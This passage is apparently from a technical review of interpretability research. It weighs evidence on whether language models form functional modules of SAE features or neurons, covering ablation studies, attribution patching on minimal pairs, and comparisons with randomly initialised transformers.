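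| Task | Change the subject | Change the question | Change both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb changes | 48% | 23% | 19% |

In the verb task, changing the question to synonyms, antonyms or past tenses never worked. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention may handle such relations better than a set of features that promotes particular words. Results for country facts in the larger Gemma-2-9B were similar to those in Gemma-2-2B, at 93%, 97% and 92%.

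These rates are somewhat optimistic, because Deng and colleagues chose the amplification strength that gave the most successes. When they changed the country, for example, success was 96% at a strength of 0.10 but 54% at 0.20.

They repeated the country task with only the most influential feature from each module and got 83%, 83% and 75%, so one feature per module is enough for most of the effect. The full modules' advantage could also come from making a larger total change, since they change more features at once. A fairer comparison would use an equally large set of other active features, with the strength tuned for that set.

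The evidence that the modules are specific is better. With the modules for country facts removed, the model still correctly answered every verb question, all the other country questions and 93% of translation questions. Removing the verb modules did more general harm, lowering accuracy on country facts to 73%.

The modules are much narrower than a lobe, and two details in the study make it harder to combine them into one. Deng and colleagues excluded features that fire on more than 1% of tokens, which removed many that might link the members of a broad group. When they ablated such general features in early experiments, the model's output became incoherent. The automatic labels were also unreliable. Some features in the modules for French, Spanish and German were labeled as being about programming, although removing those modules made the model stop translating.

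### The same feature, different effects

Even a single feature may have no fixed effect on the output. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* tests this at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the same layer as the lobes, with three types of SAE and dictionaries of about 65,000 features.

The study first shows that removing certain small sets of features lowers the model's accuracy. In one task, the prompt assigns an arbitrary label to each pair of trigger words, and the model has to find a pair among distractors and give its label. Nine features from one SAE were active at the last token of nearly every prompt. Removing all nine reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features that fired about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6%, averaged over 20 such control sets. Accuracy fell further without the chosen features than without the controls in all 12 combinations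 of four tasks and three SAE types, though in one case the difference was only 95.7% against 98.3%.

Researchers chose these features by when they fire, so firing can be a good guide to which features matter, at least when researchers already have a task in mind and look at the token where the model answers. This partly offsets the poor result for groups of active neurons in Llama-3.1-8B.

The team then removed one feature at a time in many contexts and recorded the change in the scores of all possible next tokens. Scaling each change to length 1 gives a direction $v_i$ for context *i*. Over *n* contexts, the average agreement is

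$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i \cdot v_k$$

*C* is 1 if removing the feature always shifts the scores in the same direction and about 0 if the shifts are unrelated. For example, removing a feature that helps the model copy a word from earlier in the prompt lowers the score of "apple" in one context and of "car" in another. Those shifts are at right angles, so *C* is 0 even though the feature does the same job both times.

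Of the 239 features chosen for copying, lookup, rule-following and translation, 159 fitted none of the patterns the team tested for. Of the other 80, 74 had diffuse effects and only three had effects in a consistent direction. Features tied to facts about which country a city is in were somewhat more orderly. Depending on the SAE, between 14% and 36% of those with enough data had effects that at least roughly followed a few directions, but only 25 out of 10,632 had effects that followed a single direction.

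Removing a feature always changes the residual stream along its decoder direction, so the variety in its effects comes from later layers. If one feature's effects can differ this much, two features with similar decoder directions may also have different effects. This weakens any inference from the geometry of the lobes to their function.

The study doesn't compare features with one another, so it leaves open whether features with similar meanings have similar effects. Anyone with the Gemma dictionary could test this by finding tokens on which two features from the same lobe are active, removing each in turn, and comparing how the output changes. Pairs from different lobes would serve as a baseline. Both removals would have to be on the same token, because differences in context could otherwise hide any similarity.

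### Testing the code lobe

Li and colleagues grouped features by when they fire, so it is misleading to remove a group and compare how much performance drops on different kinds of text. Suppose 41 features are active on each token, and the code lobe supplies 30 of them on code but only 15 on dialogue. Removing the lobe removes twice as many active features on code, so performance will probably drop more on code even if every feature matters equally. Comparing against the removal of a random half of the dictionary does not correct for this, because that would remove about 20 active features per token on both.

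A fairer control would remove the same number of active features on each token as removing the lobe does, which is 30 on code and 15 on dialogue. It would choose them at random from all the features active on that token, with similar strengths. If removing the lobe harmed performance on code more than this control did, the lobe's features would be contributing more to code than the other features active on the same tokens. The difference might be hard to detect, because a random 30 of the 41 features active on a code token would include about 22 from the lobe. Testing only the features that lean most strongly towards code would reduce the overlap.

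The sufficiency test would keep the code lobe, remove the other features and measure how well the model still predicts code and dialogue. The baseline should be the model running on the SAE's full reconstruction rather than on its original activations. Otherwise the measured damage would include the SAE's own reconstruction error.

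## Whether tasks from different domains use different neurons

Shilov and colleagues found their groups first and then tested what each one did. Researchers can also start from the tasks. For example, they can find which neurons matter for several coding and grammar tasks, then check whether coding tasks share more of these neurons with each other than with grammar tasks. This method doesn't need a clustering algorithm, but its results depend on which tasks the researchers choose and how they define "matter".

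### Minimal pairs and attribution patching

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) wrote every task in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* as a set of minimal pairs, which are pairs of prompts that are almost the same but have different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", while "The key on the table" should continue with "is". An arithmetic pair is "132 - 129 =", with the answer 3, and "130 - 129 =", with the answer 1.

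They ran both prompts through the model and gave each neuron *i* a score:

$$a_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right) \frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

The two values of *z* are the neuron's activations at the last token of each prompt, and *m* is the margin by which the model's output favors the original prompt's answer over the other one. The score, computed by a method called attribution patching, estimates how much this margin would shrink if the neuron's activation on the original prompt were replaced with its activation on the alternative prompt.

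Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on the "keys" prompt and 1 on the "key" prompt, and raising its activation by 1 would raise the margin for "are" by 0.5. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. A neuron with the same two activations but no influence on the verb scores 0. So does a neuron with an activation of 4 on both prompts, even if the model couldn't choose a verb without it.

The same thing happens in arithmetic. A neuron that only recognises the minus sign should be about equally active on "132 - 129 =" and "130 - 129 =", so attribution patching scores it close to zero, although a model that missed the minus sign would get both answers wrong. The method finds the neurons that carry the difference between two prompts. Shilov and colleagues instead estimated the effect of setting a neuron to zero, which could give the minus-sign neuron a high score.

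Attribution patching, like other kinds of attribution, is fast. It scores all of the roughly 1.3 million neurons in the study's smallest model from one run on each prompt and one gradient calculation.

### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues took their four domains from neuroscience, where different brain networks support each of them:

- Language has 8 tasks, such as matching a verb to its subject or naming the category that sapphires belong to.
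- Formal reasoning has 20, of which nine are arithmetic, four are logic and seven are code and simple algorithms.
- Physical reasoning has 9, such as whether a rubber duck floats.
- Social reasoning has 9, such as how somebody feels after winning a competition.

The six models have between 24 and 123 billion parameters and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. A task counted only if each model answered both prompts correctly in at least 60% of the task's pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

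For each task, the researchers added up each neuron's scores over all the task's pairs and kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which is 1,311 to 2,523 depending on the model. The overlap between two tasks' neurons, measured by Jaccard similarity, averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Overlap was higher within domains in each of the six models.

They then tested whether the neurons for one task affect performance on other tasks. While the model worked on a target task, they replaced the activations of another task's top neurons with the values those neurons have on the target task's alternative prompt. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't.

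| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop on the same domain (points) | Accuracy drop on other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language neurons were the most selective. Replacing them harmed other language tasks about 44 times as much as it harmed reasoning tasks. Social neurons had the weakest effect on their own domain, and the difference between 7.9 and 2.0 was not statistically significant.

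This experiment has a better control than most of those in the previous section. The control neurons come from another domain and are equal in number to the ones under test. The model uses them for something, so the small drops across domains can't come from picking neurons that never matter.

Formal reasoning strongly affects the overall averages because its 20 tasks make up 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average overlap would be 11.4% instead of 12.9%, and the average accuracy drop would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9.

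Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by their overlaps without using the domain labels. They linked each task to its five nearest neighbours, applied hierarchical clustering, and cut the result into four groups. These groups closely matched the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, but the researchers chose the number of groups themselves, and three or seven might have described the overlaps better.

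### How much overlap makes a module?

Jaccard similarities are easier to judge as shares of each list. If two lists contain 2,000 neurons each, a similarity of 12.9% means that they share about 457, or 23% of each list, and a similarity of 3.0% means that they share about 117, or 6%. So a typical pair of tasks from one domain shares less than a quarter of its top neurons. Many tasks in a domain may use a common core of neurons, but the average overlap doesn't establish this, because it could also come from many partial overlaps between particular pairs.

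The overlap across domains is small but far above chance. Two random lists of 0.1% of a model's neurons would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.05%, and the measured similarity is around 60 times higher. Some of this is expected because the important neurons are concentrated in the middle and late layers, which makes any two lists more likely to share neurons. Some neurons probably also help with every kind of answer.

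The contrast between domains weakens as the lists get longer:

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

Longer lists overlap more even by chance, but two lists of 5% of neurons would still overlap by only about 2.6%. The ablations followed the same trend. In Qwen2.5-32B, replacing the top 5% of neurons for a different domain lowered accuracy on a task by nearly 17 points, compared with 43 points for neurons from the task's own domain. The specialised neurons are therefore the few with the most influence, and several domains share a much larger group of less influential neurons.

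How far accuracy drops also depends on the kind of ablation. Giving a neuron its activation from the alternative prompt removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Han and colleagues repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B with each neuron set to its average activation instead. The drop shrank from 32.9 to 8.0 points within the formal domain, from 19.6 to 6.2 within language, and from 14.9 to 1.8 within physical reasoning. Ablating neurons from the same domain still reduced accuracy more than ablating neurons from other domains, usually by a factor of two or more. But since accuracy fell by only 2 to 8 points, the model can mostly do these tasks without what the neurons contribute.

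Han and colleagues call this organization modular and compare it to the human brain. The evidence for selective influence is good, but the results don't support the idea of a self-contained part that does a whole job, which "modular" can also suggest. Neurons from all four domains sit in the same layers, most of the neurons listed for one task aren't listed for the next, and the analysis didn't include attention.

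### Code next to arithmetic and logic

This study puts code in the same domain as arithmetic and logic because brain imaging links all three to the multiple demand network. This grouping was made before any measurement in a language model, so the domain's high average overlap doesn't by itself show that code and mathematics belong together.

The 14.2% average overlap among formal tasks could come mostly from tasks of the same type. Of the 190 pairs of formal tasks, 63 are within one type, such as two arithmetic tasks, and 127 are between types, such as code and logic. Even if tasks of different types overlapped by only 3.1%, the same as formal tasks do with the other three domains, an overlap of about 37% between tasks of the same type would produce the 14.2% average. An overlap that high is plausible for pairs like two-number and three-number addition.

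Han and colleagues report that mathematics and code share substantially more neurons than mathematics and physical reasoning do, and the clustering is mostly consistent with this. The five-module division by Yu and colleagues, found without task labels, also put mathematics and code together. But the study reports only one average for the whole formal domain, so it isn't clear how close mathematics and code are.

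The code tasks may also account for some of the sharing. In each Python task, the model reads a short function and predicts what it returns or prints. One example multiplies 4 by 4 and adds 3, and its paired example multiplies by 3 instead, which changes the answer from 19 to 48. A model needs arithmetic to answer these whether or not it processes code and mathematics alike. Other tasks only require picking an item from a list or swapping two variables, so their overlap with arithmetic would be more informative.

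None of the tasks tests how the model *writes* code, for example by predicting the next variable name or closing a bracket. The tasks also include no dialogue or scientific text. The social tasks describe people, but mostly in single sentences such as "Ali gives orders to Wei". The study therefore provides evidence about at most one of the three Gemma lobes.

### Could shared vocabulary explain it?

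The overlap in neurons may only reflect what the prompts are about, because tasks in the same domain use similar words. For example, physical tasks mention objects and materials, while social tasks mention people and feelings. Seven of the nine physical tasks also share a template, with two worked examples before the question.

The minimal pairs partly address this objection. Whatever appears in both prompts tends to cancel, so a neuron that only responds to people's names should score near zero. The words that differ between the prompts are a bigger problem. Several social tasks contrast something pleasant with something unpleasant, such as "won" with "lost" or "better" with "worse", so a neuron that tracks whether a word is positive could matter for all of them without performing social reasoning.

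Han and colleagues offer two replies. First, they ran the same analysis on GPT-2 Small, which can represent what social and physical words mean but can't do most of the tasks. It answered both prompts correctly in 77% of language pairs, but in only 3% of formal, 5% of physical and 9% of social pairs. The last three scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually picks the same answer for both prompts. Same-domain overlap was 2.67 times cross-domain overlap, a much weaker effect than in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57 and was only borderline significant. If vocabulary were enough to produce the four domains, they should have appeared in GPT-2 too.

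This comparison is limited evidence. When a model gives the same answer to both prompts, attribution patching has little difference to trace to particular neurons, and the top neurons may be mostly noise. Noisy lists would overlap very little regardless of how the model organizes its vocabulary. GPT-2 Small has only about 37,000 neurons, so each list of the top 0.1% would contain about 37. A comparison with a large model that handles the contrast correctly but fails at the reasoning would be more informative.

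For the second reply, Han and colleagues measured the similarity of the prompts directly, in four ways that ranged from simple word counts to sentence embeddings (vectors from a model trained to match human judgements of similarity in meaning). They clustered the tasks by each measure, then used a regression to estimate how much more two tasks from the same domain overlap than two tasks from different domains whose prompts are equally similar. The last column gives this difference in standard deviations of the overlap.

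| Measure of prompt similarity | Match with the four domains (adjusted Rand index) | Extra overlap within a domain |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| Word vectors (GloVe) | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Sentence embeddings (SBERT) | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own input vectors | 0.04 | 0.42 |

None of these measures recovers the domains nearly as well as the neurons do (0.78), and the extra overlap is statistically significant in every row, so vocabulary alone can't explain it. But with sentence embeddings, the strictest control, the extra overlap is only 0.14 standard deviations. Without any control, the gap between same-domain and cross-domain pairs was at least 0.68 standard deviations in each of the six models. The two calculations differ in detail, but they suggest that a good part of the gap is associated with how similar the prompts are in meaning. That part isn't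 necessarily an artefact, because problems that call for the same reasoning often read alike, and the regression can't separate the effect of shared reasoning from that of similar wording.

### Same expression, different task

Varying either the wording or the reasoning while keeping the other fixed separates them more cleanly. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) does this with five models of up to 8 billion parameters, including Gemma-2-2B. In one task, the model calculates "2 * 1 + 3". In another, it does the same calculation written out in words and answers in words. In a third, it gets the expression in digits and writes it out in words without calculating the result.

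The study compared circuits instead of neurons. A circuit here is the top 2.5% of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks, ranked by how much they matter for a task. The study scored the connections with a more accurate version of attribution patching that averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts.

Kisako and colleagues found relatively similar circuits for calculating in digits and in words, although the two tasks share almost no vocabulary. The circuits for calculating an expression and for spelling it out were not especially similar, even though the expression was the same. Both results go against the idea that wording determines which parts of the model matter.

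In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for spelling out expressions could also do the calculations reasonably well. Kisako and colleagues think this is because a circuit of fixed size includes connections that spelling out doesn't need. When they kept only the smallest circuit that could spell out the expressions, it did less well on the calculations. They also scored only the first token of each answer. For spelling out "2 * 1 + 3", that token is "two", so spelling out was a much easier task than calculating.

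The study also compared arithmetic and grammar tasks that should be most alike, because both require working out which parts belong together. In the arithmetic task, the model must identify which term to calculate first in an expression such as "6 + 2 * 5". In the grammar task, it must identify the head word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. The circuit for each task performed poorly on the other.

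### Less agreement in earlier work

Other studies found weaker or patchier divisions. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared circuits in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Five tasks tested the form of language, such as verb agreement and plurals of invented words. The others required the models to use language for something else, such as recalling a capital city, tracking which object is in which box, or naming a year later than 1842.

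If a model had one network for language, the circuits for the language-form tasks should overlap heavily with one another and little with the rest. The median overlap, measured as intersection over union (Jaccard similarity), was 0.15 between two language-form tasks, 0.11 between two other tasks, and 0.11 between a language-form task and another task. Much of the overlap came from MLP blocks, which appeared in every circuit, but excluding everything common to all the circuits reduced the overall median only from 0.11 to 0.10. The team also tested sums written only in symbols in Llama-3-8B, in case the use of English had obscured the division between the two kinds of task. The circuit for these sums didn't overlap much with any other, including the one for comparing years.

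Hanna and colleagues found a clearer split with another measure, which they call cross-task faithfulness. They ran the model on one task while keeping intact only the circuit from another, and calculated how much of the original performance returned. The median was 0.11 between language-form tasks and 0.14 between the other tasks. When the circuit came from one kind of task and the test from the other, the median was only 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction. Clustering the tasks by these scores put all the language-form tasks together.

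The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally. If two circuits of 1,000 connections each share 100, their overlap is 100/1,900, or about 0.05. But if those 100 connections account for most of both circuits' performance, each circuit will still be fairly good at the other's task. Two circuits can also have a high overlap but do poorly at each other's tasks, if the connections they share hardly affect performance. Kisako and colleagues also conclude that a low overlap doesn't have to mean that two mechanisms are independent. Even so, a faithfulness of 0.11 means that a circuit for one grammar task typically restores only about a tenth of the performance on another.

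Model size or the choice of tasks might explain how this fits with the fourfold difference in overlap in the larger models. Han and colleagues drew several of their language tasks from closely related kinds of agreement, and *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that such tasks share units. The length of the lists probably matters too. When Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with individual units, the circuits were much larger than those made of connections, which averaged at most about 3% of the model. With lists of 5%, the difference in the larger models shrank to a ratio of 1.4. Both studies could therefore be right if a small number of highly influential neurons are specialised and most of what a task uses is not.

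AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a method from brain imaging. They showed each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of invented words, and picked the units whose activations were most reliably higher for the sentences. Setting the top 1% of units to zero severely damaged the models' language. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of", but when random units were removed instead, it still produced "jumps over the lazy dog".

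The same approach worked much less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested ablations in ten models and found specialised units for demanding reasoning in only three and for social inference in only four.

Hanna and colleagues doubt that the language units form a language network. A few units in each layer have activations up to 20 times larger than the others, and disturbing them breaks the model. A method based on differences in activation might simply pick those units. This criticism seems partly too strong, because AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units by a t-statistic, which divides the difference by its standard error. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves its t-statistic unchanged, so large activations alone wouldn't get a unit selected. But if even a few of these units were selected for some other reason, setting them to zero could still ruin the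 output, and a random selection would rarely include them.

The "units" here are also single numbers in the residual stream, not MLP neurons. A set of these numbers is a less natural candidate for a working part of the model than a set of MLP neurons.

### Programming languages and English

Code contains a lot of English in its keywords, variable names and comments, so a model is unlikely to use entirely separate neurons for the two. The language units that AlKhamissi and colleagues identified responded more strongly to English sentences than to C++ code or equations. But this comparison measures only how active the units are, and they may still be necessary for writing C++.

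*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) examines neurons across 11 programming languages and English. It uses entropy to identify neurons specific to one language. For each neuron, it measures how often the neuron is active on text in each language, scales these frequencies to add up to 1, and calculates their entropy. A neuron active only on Python has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on all 12 languages has the maximum, ln 12, or about 2.48, so low entropy marks a specialised neuron. The study notes that it is difficult to find English-specific neurons whose removal doesn't also affect other languages.

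This is compatible with the finding that the very selective language neurons in the larger models barely affected formal reasoning. Those neurons distinguish grammatical forms such as "key" and "keys", or "this" and "these", and working out what a Python function returns seldom depends on such distinctions. Neurons that are active on English in general could help with code in many other ways, such as interpreting a function's name.

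### Why this doesn't settle the question about features

These results give little support to the Gemma lobes, although both group code with mathematics and separate them from English. Minimal pairs remove the differences in text type that define the lobes. Both prompts in a coding pair are code, so a feature that fires throughout Python text would be equally active on the two and score close to zero. In the lobe analysis, the same feature would be a typical member of the code group. Attribution patching would therefore miss most of the features in the lobes even if the lobes accurately showed how features follow the type of text.

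Neurons and features don't correspond one to one. Two coding tasks could rely on different neurons that write to the same features, and two features in different lobes could depend on some of the same neurons. So the amount of neuron overlap between tasks isn't enough to show whether their features belong to the same group.

The scales also differ greatly. The lists in the larger models hold 0.1% of neurons and concern a single token, while the code lobe holds about half the features in a dictionary and comes from blocks of 256 tokens. Gemma-2-2B is less than a tenth the size of the smallest model that Han and colleagues tested for their main result. If the division depends on a model being able to do the tasks, a small model may have less of it.

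A direct test would apply attribution patching to the features themselves. A researcher could run minimal pairs for code, arithmetic and grammar through Gemma-2-2B, score the SAE features at layer 12, and record which lobe the top-scoring features belong to. The baseline should be all the features active on the same prompts, because most features active on code will come from the code lobe whether or not they affect the model's output.

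Sums written in words would be especially useful because they look like English but require arithmetic. If the features that matter for "two times one plus three" came from the code and mathematics lobe more often than the other features active on that prompt, the lobe would reflect something about the computation. If they came from the English lobes in the usual proportion, the lobes would reflect the appearance of the text. Gemma-2-2B is barely accurate enough for this test. Kisako and colleagues measured its accuracy on three-number sums at 66.6% in digits and 41.2% in words, so the researcher would have to keep only the pairs it answers correctly.

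## Comparing trained networks with untrained ones

Code is full of tokens such as "def" and "{" that rarely appear in conversation, so a network can respond differently to code and conversation before it has learned anything. An untrained transformer also turns each token into a vector and passes it through attention and MLP layers, using random weights. If its features also form a code group and a conversation group, the grouping doesn't depend on learning. Shuffled labels and random directions can't test this, because both baselines start from features of a trained model.

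Suppose that a tenth of the blocks in a corpus are code, and that an SAE trained on an untrained model has one feature for "def" and another for "return". Each token appears in half of the code blocks and 1% of the non-code blocks, and the two tokens appear independently within each kind of block. The phi coefficient between the two features is then about 0.39, whatever the model's weights are. As long as the SAE learns features for single tokens, grouping features by co-firing will almost certainly produce a code group.

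It is hard to predict whether an untrained model's features for code tokens such as "def" and "return" would point in similar directions. The vectors for these tokens start out random and unrelated. But attention with random weights tends to spread over many earlier positions, so it adds something like an average of the preceding tokens, which in a Python file are mostly code. If the sparse autoencoder includes a little of that average in the decoder directions of both features, they will share a faint "code" direction even though the model has not been trained.

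### How to run the control

For the Gemma lobes, a researcher would:

1. replace the weights of Gemma-2-2B with random ones;
2. train an SAE on layer 12 of the random model, and another on layer 12 of the trained model with the same text and settings;
3. run both on the same blocks, with thresholds that make the features fire about equally often;
4. calculate phi, ask spectral clustering for the same number of groups, and repeat both tests of direction;
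5. do all this with several sets of random weights.

| Result in the untrained model | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| No code group | The grouping depends on what the model has learned |
| A code group, but direction doesn't predict it | The text can explain the group, but the match with direction depends on learning |
| A code group, and direction predicts it as well as in the trained model | The text, the architecture and the SAE are enough to explain both |

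The result could easily fall between the last two rows. If a feature's direction predicted its lobe with 65% accuracy in the untrained model and 80% in the trained one, training would strengthen the match but wouldn't be its only cause.

Training can place features close together because they occur together, as it did in the word autoencoder of Prieto and colleagues, so even a large difference between trained and untrained networks wouldn't show that the lobes do different jobs. The lobes could still be useful if the difference were small, since a model could learn to use a division that was there from the start.

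### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. One version of each model had its initial weights from before training. Two others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and one of these kept the trained token embeddings. As a negative control, they gave every token in the trained model a new random vector each time it appeared, so no token had a consistent input.

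A language model described each of 100 features sampled from each SAE, based on text that activates the feature. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones that activate the feature. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. Random and trained transformers had similar scores, and the negative control was far from both.

The features themselves were less similar. One feature from a random version of Pythia-6.9B fires on the token "lat", whether it comes from "latimes", "superlativeness" or the surname Dovlatov. A feature from layer 8 of the trained model fires on phrases about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured this difference using the entropy of each feature's activation across the vocabulary, which is low if the feature fires on only a few different tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In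 the random ones, it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

A reply in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* argues that the scores are similar because "fires on this token" is the easiest kind of description to write and check. The score also doesn't reflect other large differences. On Pythia-1B, SAEs with very few features rebuilt the activations much less accurately but got similar interpretability scores. Heap and colleagues claim only that a high average score isn't enough to show that SAEs learn something from training, not that they learn nothing from it.

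The same discussion quotes an earlier test in which Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a version of their one-layer model with random weights. Many of the features fired on single tokens such as "span" or "file". Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, including LaTeX and code, and the team couldn't find a sensible meaning for them. They concluded that training creates a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone. However, a feature without a sensible meaning can still join a code group if it fires more often on code, as some features of the random model apparently did.

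The lobes in the trained Gemma are unlikely to consist mainly of single-token features. They come from layer 12, and *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, which covers 3.5 million features in five models, found that such features are concentrated in layer 0. A code group in an untrained Gemma could therefore fire on the same documents as the trained model's code group but contain very different features.

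### Random directions inside the SAE

Another option is to keep the trained model and make part of the SAE random. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and elsewhere. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder instead. In a third, they trained the decoder directions but kept each one's cosine similarity with its random starting point at 0.8 or more.

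These restricted SAEs did about as well as ordinary ones. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 when used to detect known concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 when used to edit facts in the model. Korznikov and colleagues also tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. The type of SAE used in GemmaScope explained 71% of the variance but recovered less than a tenth of the features, nearly all of them common. Good scores therefore don't show that the directions in a dictionary are ones the model itself uses.

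An SAE with a fixed random decoder would also be a stricter baseline for the lobes. Li and colleagues gave random directions to features whose firing was already settled, which removed any link between direction and firing. With a fixed decoder, the SAE learns when to use each random direction. To rebuild any component that activations on code share, it has to use features whose directions happen to point partly along that component. Those features would fire more on code, so a classifier might predict their lobe from their random directions. If its accuracy were close to the Gemma study's figure of about 80%, the match between lobes and directions could follow just from the SAE's task of rebuilding activations.

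### Which neurons respond to which text

The earliest comparison of this kind for types of text used neurons. *Modularity in Transformers* (Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman, 2024) compared Mistral 7B and the image classifier ViT with one randomly initialised copy of each.

For each type of text, they selected the neurons whose average activation on that text stood out most from their average on a broad sample of The Pile. In the trained Mistral, they set the number of neurons by removing them until the model's accuracy at predicting the next token of that text fell by about 20%. This took 3.4% of the neurons on average.

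Removing the code neurons reduced accuracy on code to 78% of its original level. Accuracy on the other types of text from The Pile stayed between 93% and 99%, except for GitHub (80%) and the question-and-answer site StackExchange (86%), where many posts contain code. The damage was fairly selective, although neurons chosen for being active on code might be expected to matter more there. A more surprising result was that accuracy on parliamentary proceedings, which belong to the dialogue lobe in Gemma, fell to 78% of its original level when the neurons selected for them were removed, but to 44% when those selected for philosophy papers were removed.

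An untrained model can't predict text, so Pochinkov and colleagues couldn't measure a loss of accuracy when they compared a trained Mistral with one that had random weights. Instead, they took the top 1% of neurons for each type of text and calculated what share of one list also appeared in another. Pairs of text types with a high overlap in the random model tended to have a high overlap in the trained one too. Training lowered most overlaps, but those between related sources, such as abstracts and full papers from the medical archive PubMed, stayed the same or rose.

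Pochinkov and colleagues call the differences between trained and random models "relatively small", though they also report large shifts for some pairs. They used only one set of random weights per model, so it is hard to tell how well either result would hold with other random weights. The similarity between trained and random models makes sense if many neurons respond to vocabulary, because PubMed abstracts and papers share medical terms that can activate the same neurons even in a model that hasn't learned what they mean.

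### Sorting neurons into experts

Untrained networks looked much less organised in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The study covered 576 narrow abilities of three kinds, which were telling apart two meanings of the same word, recognising correct facts, and doing standard language tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. For each ability, the team picked the 1% of neurons in a layer whose activation best predicted the right answer. In untrained models, the sets picked for any two abilities shared only about 1% of their neurons, as expected by chance, even when the abilities were of the same kind. The choice of tests probably explains this result. Telling apart two meanings of a word means comparing sentences that contain the same word, and these differ less in vocabulary than code and chat do, so random neurons have less difference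 to respond to.

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether the selected neurons were concentrated in particular experts. A mixture-of-experts layer consists of several separate blocks, called experts, and the model normally uses only some of them for each token. The team studied a mixture-of-experts model, Switch Transformer, and an ordinary model, T5. They divided each layer of T5 into 16 experts of equal size using MoEfication, a method that aims to group neurons that are often active together. They counted an expert as "functional" if it held significantly more of the selected neurons than it would under a random division.

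| T5 model and grouping | Functional experts for word meaning | For facts | For tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, random groups | 1.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Trained, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Trained, MoEfication groups | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |

In the middle row, a quarter of the random groups in the trained model passed the test for word meaning, because some neurons are good at many of these abilities and a group that happens to contain a few of them will pass. Training therefore accounts for most of the difference between the first and last rows for word meaning, while the grouping accounts for nearly all of it for tasks.

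The table doesn't include an untrained model with MoEfication groups. Pochinkov and colleagues later made roughly that comparison on Mistral 7B, using the neurons they had identified for different types of text. These neurons were more concentrated in particular groups in the trained model than in the random one, but less so in the middle layers than near either end. The Gemma lobes also come from the middle of their model.

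Zhang and colleagues tested whether functional experts matter by adding random noise to them in the last four layers of T5, this time with 96 experts per layer. Disturbing the top 10% of experts in those layers, about 3% of all experts, cut average accuracy by nearly 30% and left the model close to guessing. Disturbing the same number of individually chosen neurons did less damage once the share was above 6%, which suggests that neurons in an expert work together. But the team ranked the experts by total score over several tasks, and accuracy also fell on tasks not used in the ranking, so the experts may serve language tasks in general rather than one function each.

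Switch Transformer performed about as well when it was restricted to either set of experts before fine-tuning on a task as it did with all of them. Its average performance was 74.5 with only the functional experts and 72.8 with only the others, compared with 73.2 for the unrestricted model.

The study also followed both models through training. At each saved checkpoint, the team ranked the experts by how well they predicted each ability and compared the ranking with the previous one. The correlation between successive rankings reached 0.9 after about 15% of training for experts, and after about 75% for single neurons. Averages over many neurons are steadier than single neurons, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because random groups of the same size also stabilised more slowly than the experts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a transformer first forms coarse groups and then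 settles what the individual neurons do.

### An overlap that exists before training

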